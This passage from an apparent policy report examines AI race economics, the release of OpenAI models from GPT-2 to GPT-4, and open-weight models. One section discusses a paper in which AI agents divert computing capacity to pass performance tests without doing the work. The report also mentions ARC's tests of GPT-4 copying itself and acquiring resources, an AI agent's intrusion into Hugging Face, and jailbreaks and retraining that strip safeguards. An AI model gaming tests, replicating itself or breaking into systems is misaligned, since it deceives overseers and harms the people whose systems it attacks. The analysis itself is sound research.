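Competition can cause an early release even if the law sets liability correctly. Choi and colleagues add a second firm and a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from releasing before rivals. This advantage could come from user data that improves the model, AI tools that speed up the firm's own research, or customers' reluctance to switch. The two firms' systems may also share flaws, since developers use similar methods and often build on the same few models.

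Some illustrative numbers make their formulas easier to follow. Suppose each system has a one-in-four chance of being unsafe. A safe system serving the whole market earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its owner 4. An immediate release then loses 0.25 on average in the first period (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4). If private tests would catch every flaw, the firms would earn most in total by both waiting for the results. Whether they do wait depends on the first-mover advantage and on how alike their systems are:

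- If an early firm keeps 90 percent of the market, and the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, going first is worth 0.30. This is more than the loss of 0.25, so both firms release early.
- If an early firm keeps 90 percent but the flaws are independent, going first is worth only 0.225, and neither firm would release early alone. But if one expects the other to release, they will share the market and the losses, so each loses only 0.125 and both go ahead.
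- If an early firm keeps only 60 percent, going first is worth at most 0.075, and both wait.

Early release is more attractive when rival firms use similar technology. A head start helps a firm only if its rival's system also turns out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe system leaves the market anyway. When the systems are alike, a firm whose own system is safe is more likely to face a safe competitor.

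Choi and colleagues describe the race in the middle case as driven by "fear of missing out". Both firms would earn more if both waited, and neither would want to release early if the other waited, so believable assurances from both might stop the race. In the first case, a firm would release early even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

Firms can also wait too long. This can happen when the risk and liability are the same as before, but tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe systems, a firm that releases first keeps 55 percent of the market, and the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Each firm's expected payoff over the two periods is then 0.25 if both release early and about 0.20 if both wait. If only one releases early, it can expect 0.16, while its rival sees what happens before deciding and can expect 0.34. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does,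 so both wait, even though both would do better by releasing early. If liability follows the formula for a single firm, society also loses from the delay, because users get a safe system later and the firms have to rely on tests that miss a fifth of unsafe ones.

In the general version of the model, as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher risks, waiting is best for the firms jointly, and competition no longer gives them a reason to release early. If the possible harm to the public is very large and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when no firm releases early.

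These results depend on release being reversible. In the economic model, one period of use reveals whether a system is safe, and withdrawing it ends the harm. The results therefore don't apply to AI systems with published weights. The main version of the model also assumes that firms split the market without cutting prices, which leaves out one of the main benefits of competition for users.

### One prize and a shared catastrophe

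In the two-firm example, each firm is liable for the harm from its own release. But a catastrophe caused by either firm's system might ruin both. Suppose there is no liability, and both firms lose an expected 6 whether one of them releases early or both do. If both wait, each still earns 4. If both release early, each gets −2. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −5.

Each firm now does best by copying its rival. If its rival waits, a firm gets 4 by waiting and 1 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −2 by racing and −5 by waiting. Waiting and racing are therefore both stable. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe would lower the last two payoffs to −8 and −11, but a firm that expected its rival to race would still race, because it would suffer the catastrophe either way.

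In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the expected loss from misaligned AI is the same for the leader and the follower in Tan's model. The loss therefore cancels out of the comparison that determines when they start racing, but it still determines whether the race is worth running.

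Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, winning has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

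This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests it could also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the shared-catastrophe example, two racing firms would each gain 6 from a rule that made both wait.

In the same model, limiting each firm's computing power always delays AGI. The limit also makes AGI safer when it arrives if there are many firms, but if there are few, it unexpectedly makes AGI more dangerous because it leaves less for safety work alongside work on capabilities. To use this result, a regulator would have to know whether today's handful of leading developers counts as few or many, which depends on quantities that experts dispute, such as the value of winning and the probability of doom.

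Economists disagree about whether more rivals mean more danger, and Mattias Polborn has reached opposite conclusions in two models. In the earlier one, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Breaking up or merging AI companies could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on which model is closer to reality.

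### When fear of disaster slows firms down

The risk of a shared catastrophe can also make firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a speed g, and firms can advance at any speed up to 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

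If the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing here means advancing only as fast as safety research.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer stable, while pacing still is.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 6 percent, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 2 and 5 percent a year. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, which is half the difference between 10 and 6 percent.

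If the risk of disaster were 1.5 percent a year, the firms in this example would race, even though the chance of disaster within 50 years would be more than half. They count only the future profits they would lose in a disaster, and everyone else would lose far more.

In the model, greater danger favours restraint because a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, which reduces the danger for both firms. In the shared-catastrophe example, a firm whose rival has already released cannot prevent the catastrophe by holding back. The size of a catastrophe can therefore deter a firm only if the firm believes its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

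Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm can build a larger lead if it can develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out and responds. Between the two cutoffs, pacing may then continue only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a reason to require transparency about internal models as well as released ones.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry might speed things up. Three laboratories are racing from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides whether another month's delay would reduce the total risk enough to be worthwhile. Let N be the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake for them and κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning. A common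 rule that maximised their joint value would accept a month's delay if it reduced the risk by at least r. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

The first term is N times r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the risk it adds. The second term is the value of getting ahead. With Gan's numbers, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, while a racing laboratory requires about 8.3 points. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common rule.

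Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data, and chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, not that the race is happening. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. The rule also serves the laboratories rather than society. It leaves out the users who would wait four more years, the people who might die in that time for lack of better medicine, and most of what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

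### Taxes when developers are optimists

A tax on harm is the standard economic remedy, but it relies on firms judging the risk correctly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a system would bring benefits of 30, which the developer collects in full through its price. The regulator estimates a 5 percent chance that the system will cause a harm of 1,000, while the developer estimates a 1 percent chance. If the developer must pay for any harm after it happens, it expects to pay 10 and releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 50, more than the benefits, so the release is a mistake.

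The regulator could instead charge 50 before release. This would stop the full release, but it wouldn't produce the right amount of testing. Trying a system on a limited group of users reveals whether it is safe, at some risk to the public. An optimistic developer expects the trial to end in a profitable release, so it wants to include too many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

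Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend controlling release directly. The regulator either allows full release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or have it withdrawn. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms run similar trials with limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 was a voluntary version of such a trial.

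The model judges welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy is best according to those beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk, the same policy delays or blocks a useful product. The model also has only one developer, which therefore cannot lose its market to a rival during the trial. It assumes that a small trial is informative and that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Altman has defended learning from release with fewer restrictions. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

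### Whether markets can restrain AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* examines whether market prices could restrain AI without a tax or a regulator. In its model, every firm ignores its effect on wages and shared risk. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to tasks their owners don't want, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. The agents' objectives give some weight to the firm's profit and some to their own test scores.

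Diversion is partly self-limiting. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to do it. But diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely. A disaster would destroy profits without affecting test scores, so an agent has less reason to do useful work as the risk rises. An economy can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with little diversion and high profits, the other with a lot of diversion and low profits.

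*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* shows that regulation could make things worse. In an example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, where firms were investing too little. Paying for more checks on AI agents doesn't always help, because better-behaved agents push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable. Moving money from AI capacity to checks can do better. The paper asked AI models for plausible parameter values, and their main answers implied little diversion for now, but these values are guesses.

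The argument needs agents that value profit at least to some degree. Prices would have no hold over an agent that didn't.

### Which remedy fits which danger

Liability works for harms that a court can trace to a firm and that the firm can afford to pay for. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage and the developer should bear a quarter of it, the developer would owe $250 billion, which could bankrupt it. Raising a penalty beyond what a firm can pay adds no deterrence, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Tan argues that liability would still help, because the same failures of alignment could cause both survivable and unsurvivable disasters. A firm that can't estimate the odds of either would hold back an uncertified system for fear of being sued over the survivable ones. This could deter a cautious firm, but an optimistic one would still release its system.

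*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is often hard to separate from product quality, so competition should encourage firms to prevent many kinds of ordinary accident. But it argues that firms neglect research on rare catastrophes, which does little to increase sales in the near term.

Minimum safety standards reduce the danger without removing the reward for speed. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves less for customers.

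A mandatory delay slows firms directly, and if it applies to everyone, no firm loses its place in the race. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of the race by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. The rule has to cover foreign laboratories, and cheating has to be detectable, because a secret advance still improves a firm's chance of winning. A delay is a poor remedy when firms are already waiting for each other to go first, or when only real use would reveal a fault that the developer could then fix.

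Whether a voluntary commitment works depends on how rivals respond. In the original two-firm example, with 20 percent liability, a firm that promises to wait gives its rival a payoff of 5. In the shared-catastrophe example, a believable promise makes the rival wait too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. A small step toward restraint may even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each firm keeps after losing.

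A firm can also commit to going slowly only while its rivals do, which protects it from being left behind. The pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave much like this. Such a commitment requires that each firm can see what the others are building.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some conditions, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. But the project would also add a competitor, which in their model makes the race more dangerous unless the project actually puts safety first. A government that feared losing to another country might not keep the project cautious for long.

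## OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By early 2023 it had a for-profit subsidiary, a $10 billion deal with Microsoft and one of the fastest-growing software products in memory, as Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. During those years it withheld one model because it feared people would misuse it, and later hurried to release another before its rivals could.

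### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. Laboratories usually published such models in full, but OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam.

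OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. By withholding the full model, it hoped to limit how many organisations could initially release a similar one and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

In May 2019, OpenAI switched to releasing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 while outside researchers studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories generated by the three larger versions, and OpenAI published the scores with the final release.

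| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Both the full model and the half-size one were convincing, but the full model was only slightly more so, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. In an earlier Cornell test, a person chose the best of GPT-2's news stories, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found these stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) add in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away.

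OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time. But if only 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website were synthetic, and the detector correctly classified 95 percent of each kind, it would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be false. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

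Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few with explicit plans, but no actual misuse. These people showed little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the people the company was worried about. The researchers could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

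These findings don't show that holding the model back prevented any harm. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had reproduced GPT-2. Before OpenAI released the full version in November, researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model therefore had some opportunity. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing, since someone still had to check its output and throw much of it away.

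OpenAI persuaded some others to be careful. The company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and a student in Munich who had reproduced GPT-2 dropped his plan to publish it after talking to other researchers. As of August 2019, nobody had published a model as large as the full GPT-2, although several groups could have. This restraint lasted about six months, at a time when nobody was making much money from language models.

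### Was the caution a publicity stunt?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used AI programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. The EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

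The attention OpenAI received doesn't mean its concern about GPT-2 was insincere. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said they weren't confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. OpenAI also finished the staged release after other laboratories had published larger models, when there was little publicity left to gain.

Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop bad actors from copying it. OpenAI's terms for its research partners lend her argument some support. Four institutions got access to the larger models, after what Solaiman and colleagues describe as extensive negotiation. The standard agreement, which a small university department would have had trouble accepting, let OpenAI block a publication on safety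 grounds and limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

Critics could not easily maintain both that GPT-2 was nothing special and that withholding it would harm science. Programmers had already built writing aids and code-completion tools on the smaller versions. OpenAI's caution meant that most users waited nine months for a modest improvement.

Hugh Zhang made a more general case for openness in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine where he was an editor. He agreed that society should restrict access to destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but thought deceptive ones were different because they lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Photoshop, he argued, had not ruined public life, because people had learned to doubt photographs. Zhang suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if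 it wanted a delay.

A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media. The Cornell results also weaken Zhang's argument, since readers who spot errors and excuse them are not learning to be sceptical. But his suggestion of a fixed date was sensible, because it would have let researchers plan and made it harder for OpenAI to use safety as an excuse for keeping the model to itself.

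### The decision to launch ChatGPT

Solaiman and colleagues had also warned in 2019 that someone would eventually build an easy interface for generating text, which would let unskilled people misuse language models. OpenAI built such an interface three years later.

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. The company had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much more capable model, and had planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots. According to Roose's sources, the plan changed because some executives worried that rivals would release their own chatbots first and thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, thirteen days after the order. It was an updated version of an unreleased chatbot and ran on a model called GPT-3.5.

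Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that "it couldn't even do arithmetic". Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "none of us were that enamored by it". According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know about the launch until after it happened.

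Solaiman wrote a few months later, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or even years. OpenAI had some excuse for skipping this research, because business customers were already using GPT-3.5 and the company thought it was adding a modest demonstration. But its executives had ordered the launch partly because they feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. If they thought the launch was important enough to rush, they should also have asked what would happen if it succeeded.

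ChatGPT's users gained a great deal. More than 30 million people tried it within two months, and OpenAI charged nothing for it until it introduced a $20 subscription in February 2023. The release also caused problems for teachers, who had no warning. Several school districts, including New York City's, banned the chatbot to prevent a flood of machine-written homework. OpenAI also had trouble making users cautious. Altman told people it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important, but millions asked it for facts and some used it as a therapist.

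### How Google and Microsoft responded

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after the launch, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to Neuron Makers, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI products, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to help review the company's AI strategy. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023.

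Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 3 February 2023 it had agreed to a $10 billion deal and was planning to put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. The Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition that followed "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

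It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without ChatGPT, because the technology was not unique to OpenAI. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released Galactica, which used the same basic technology, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*. Meta withdrew it after three days of complaints that it made things up. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had a chatbot called Claude that it was holding back to avoid adding to the excitement about AI. OpenAI itself had planned to release chatbots with GPT-4 within a few months.

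Rivals learned from ChatGPT's popularity how many people wanted a chatbot, which nobody had known. People used it even though it invented facts. After Galactica, Google could reasonably have concluded that the public would not tolerate such a system. What Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity probably explains more of its sudden change of plan than any technical advance does.

Google and the others would probably have learned the same thing from GPT-4 in the spring. If so, OpenAI brought the race forward by three or four months, and it deserves credit for only those months of benefit to users and blame for only those months of harm, rather than for everything chatbots have done since. If rivals would otherwise have stayed cautious for years, OpenAI deserves far more of both. No one can tell from the record which would have happened, because the big companies made all their later decisions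 after seeing ChatGPT succeed.

### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The released version complied with requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5.

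The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources. It found the early versions it was given ineffective at this, but it could not train them further for the task and never tested the version released to the public. Users continued to find prompts that got around the model's refusals.

OpenAI wrote that it waited six months to release GPT-4 partly to avoid adding to a race among developers. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. To study this risk, it recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and marketing of GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

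The forecasters predicted that OpenAI could reduce acceleration by delaying GPT-4 another six months and by publicising it more quietly than it had GPT-3 in 2020. The system card, the safety document attached to the report, doesn't give the expected size of either effect.

OpenAI did not delay GPT-4 by the extra six months, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023. It released the model roughly when it had planned to before ChatGPT existed. It also doubted that quieter publicity would help, because it had learned from recent launches that a low profile has little effect when people can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT is one example, since OpenAI had announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman.

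This decision has a reasonable defence. The forecasters were predicting the speed of the race, not whether a delay would leave people better off. Waiting six more months would have kept millions of users on GPT-3.5 instead of a better and safer model, and a competitor might have used the time to catch up. OpenAI also commissioned and published a forecast that might count against its own launch date, which few companies would do.

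But OpenAI did not make that defence. It said only that the launch balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from use. It published no estimate of what users would lose by waiting, so outsiders could not check that balance. OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4 before release, partly to avoid a race. During those months it launched ChatGPT, partly because it feared that rivals would get ahead. The testing may have made GPT-4 safer, but OpenAI had already sped up its rivals more than a quiet launch of GPT-4 that spring could offset.

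OpenAI had also become more secretive. In 2019 it had published GPT-2's size and described how the model worked, but in 2023 it gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". VentureBeat collected angry reactions from researchers, one of whom said the "open" in OpenAI's name no longer applied. Because OpenAI gave both reasons together, outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy protected the public rather than the company's lead. Zhang's worry that GPT-2 might start a move away from openness looks better founded after GPT-4 than it did in 2019, though commercial pressure alone could have produced the same result.

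### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI had foreseen the danger of a race in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI quoted this promise in the GPT-4 system card as evidence of its concern about racing.

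Such a promise could make a race safer if competitors believed it, since a firm willing to join the winner has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI alone decided whether a rival was close enough, safe enough and sufficiently aligned with its values, and it had a strong interest in deciding that none was. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and the better it did this, the less likely a rival was to get ahead of it.

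The promise also applied only to the last stage of a race. It did not restrain OpenAI's launches in November 2022 and March 2023, since nobody had shown that a rival was within two years of AGI. But those launches helped determine how many companies would be competing in that last stage, and how hard.

Even so, in a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI listed the clause among the arrangements meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. In April 2026, the company published new principles without the clause (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. This is nearly the opposite of the Charter's remedy, which was for one competitor to drop out.

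### The letter asking for a pause

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. According to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, the signatories included AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI.

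The signatories described "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They wanted the laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, so users would have kept what they already had. The pause would have delayed GPT-4's successors, whereas the forecasters' six-month delay would have held back GPT-4 itself after it was finished.

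The letter's critics also disagreed with one another. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about what to pause. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender thought it focused on imagined future minds and neglected the people AI companies were already harming. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that a moratorium would delay valuable uses in education and health care, and that governments should not halt a technology they didn't understand.

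Setting the limit at GPT-4 raised another problem. OpenAI had already reached it, while its competitors could have continued training until they caught up. That would have suited signatories who ran rival companies, and Musk announced one of his own, xAI, in July. It might also have made the next stage more dangerous, because firms in the original race model take the greatest risks when they are evenly matched. But a company with a comfortable lead and no rules could use that lead to go faster, and six months of negotiation might have produced some rules.

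No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May, Google said it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. By late September, when a six-month pause would have ended, no company had released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4. The letter had little to do with this, because building such a model took longer than six months anyway. Users would have noticed a real pause mainly in 2024, when the next generation of models would have arrived later.

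## Models whose weights anyone can download

OpenAI hosted GPT-4, so it would have kept control of the model during a pause on training. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control.

### What users gain and what developers give up

Running a downloaded model can cost much less than using a hosted one. Meta said developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A company can also keep confidential data on its own machines and use the same version for years, whatever its supplier does.

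Downloadable models can also help defenders investigate an attack when hosted models won't. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an unreleased model of its own, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions with hosted models, but safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which they ran themselves. Providers of hosted models could meet the same need by giving known emergency teams special access. Hugging Face advised providers to keep their safeguards and defenders to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

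Outside researchers can also study a downloaded model without the developer's permission. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) lists this as an argument for open weights, along with the danger of only a few actors controlling powerful AI. The arguments it lists against open weights are that more people could misuse the model and that it is hard to make sure everyone runs it safely.

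A company that hosts a model can notice when someone keeps asking for help with malware and close the account. If the user downloads the model instead, the developer never sees the requests. The developer can train the model to refuse them before releasing it, but a user can retrain it to comply. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing one recent model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

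### Why companies publish their weights

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, arguing that businesses wanted to customise their models and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could give a model away and still gain if other companies built on it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Its licence let anyone use and change it, and DeepSeek published six smaller versions on the same day. Most Chinese laboratories have since taken a similar approach. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes the commercial logic as a loop. Free weights and low prices attract users, whose changes improve the models and attract more users. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 variants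 of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that it is still unclear whether companies can turn this popularity into lasting profits.

OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. Before release, OpenAI retrained the models for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It kept its strongest models on its own servers, so it could avoid giving away its main product while serving customers who wanted to run a model themselves.

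Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 and began selling access to it on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Few users have that much hardware, so many will still pay Moonshot or another company to run it for them. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a very large model and keep much of its revenue from hosting it.

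Some developers are already becoming less open. According to the House committees, some big businesses must now negotiate their own terms with the developer before using a model, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less certain, noting that observers have predicted a closure since R1 came out, yet Chinese companies have kept publishing. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and "security and controllability".

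If every developer stopped publishing model weights, users would keep the copies they have but get no new versions. A downloaded model therefore frees a business from its supplier only while that version remains good enough.

### Whom withholding delays

Developers often say they withhold weights to keep a model from attackers, but attackers may be able to steal the weights, use a rival's release, or train their own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute for it. Volunteers who maintain free software may have fewer ways to find a substitute than a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

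In Commey's model, members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that a member still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That person would have had the model if the developer had released it at the start, so e^(−λt) is also the share of the model's usefulness that release adds after t years.

Commey's baseline rate for finding a substitute is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rate is close to zero for casual misusers, who would do harm only if it were easy and have almost no way to find a substitute.

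| Time since release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | nearly 100% |

Release increases defenders' use of a model more than sophisticated attackers' use at every date, but it increases casual misusers' use the most. Whether release is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group would prevent or cause with the model. Suppose that with full use of it, defenders would prevent 10 units of harm a year, sophisticated attackers would cause 8 and casual misusers would cause 1. After one year, release prevents about 5 units of harm and adds about 4.1, so society gains. If casual misusers would cause 3 units instead of 1, release adds about 6.1 and society loses.

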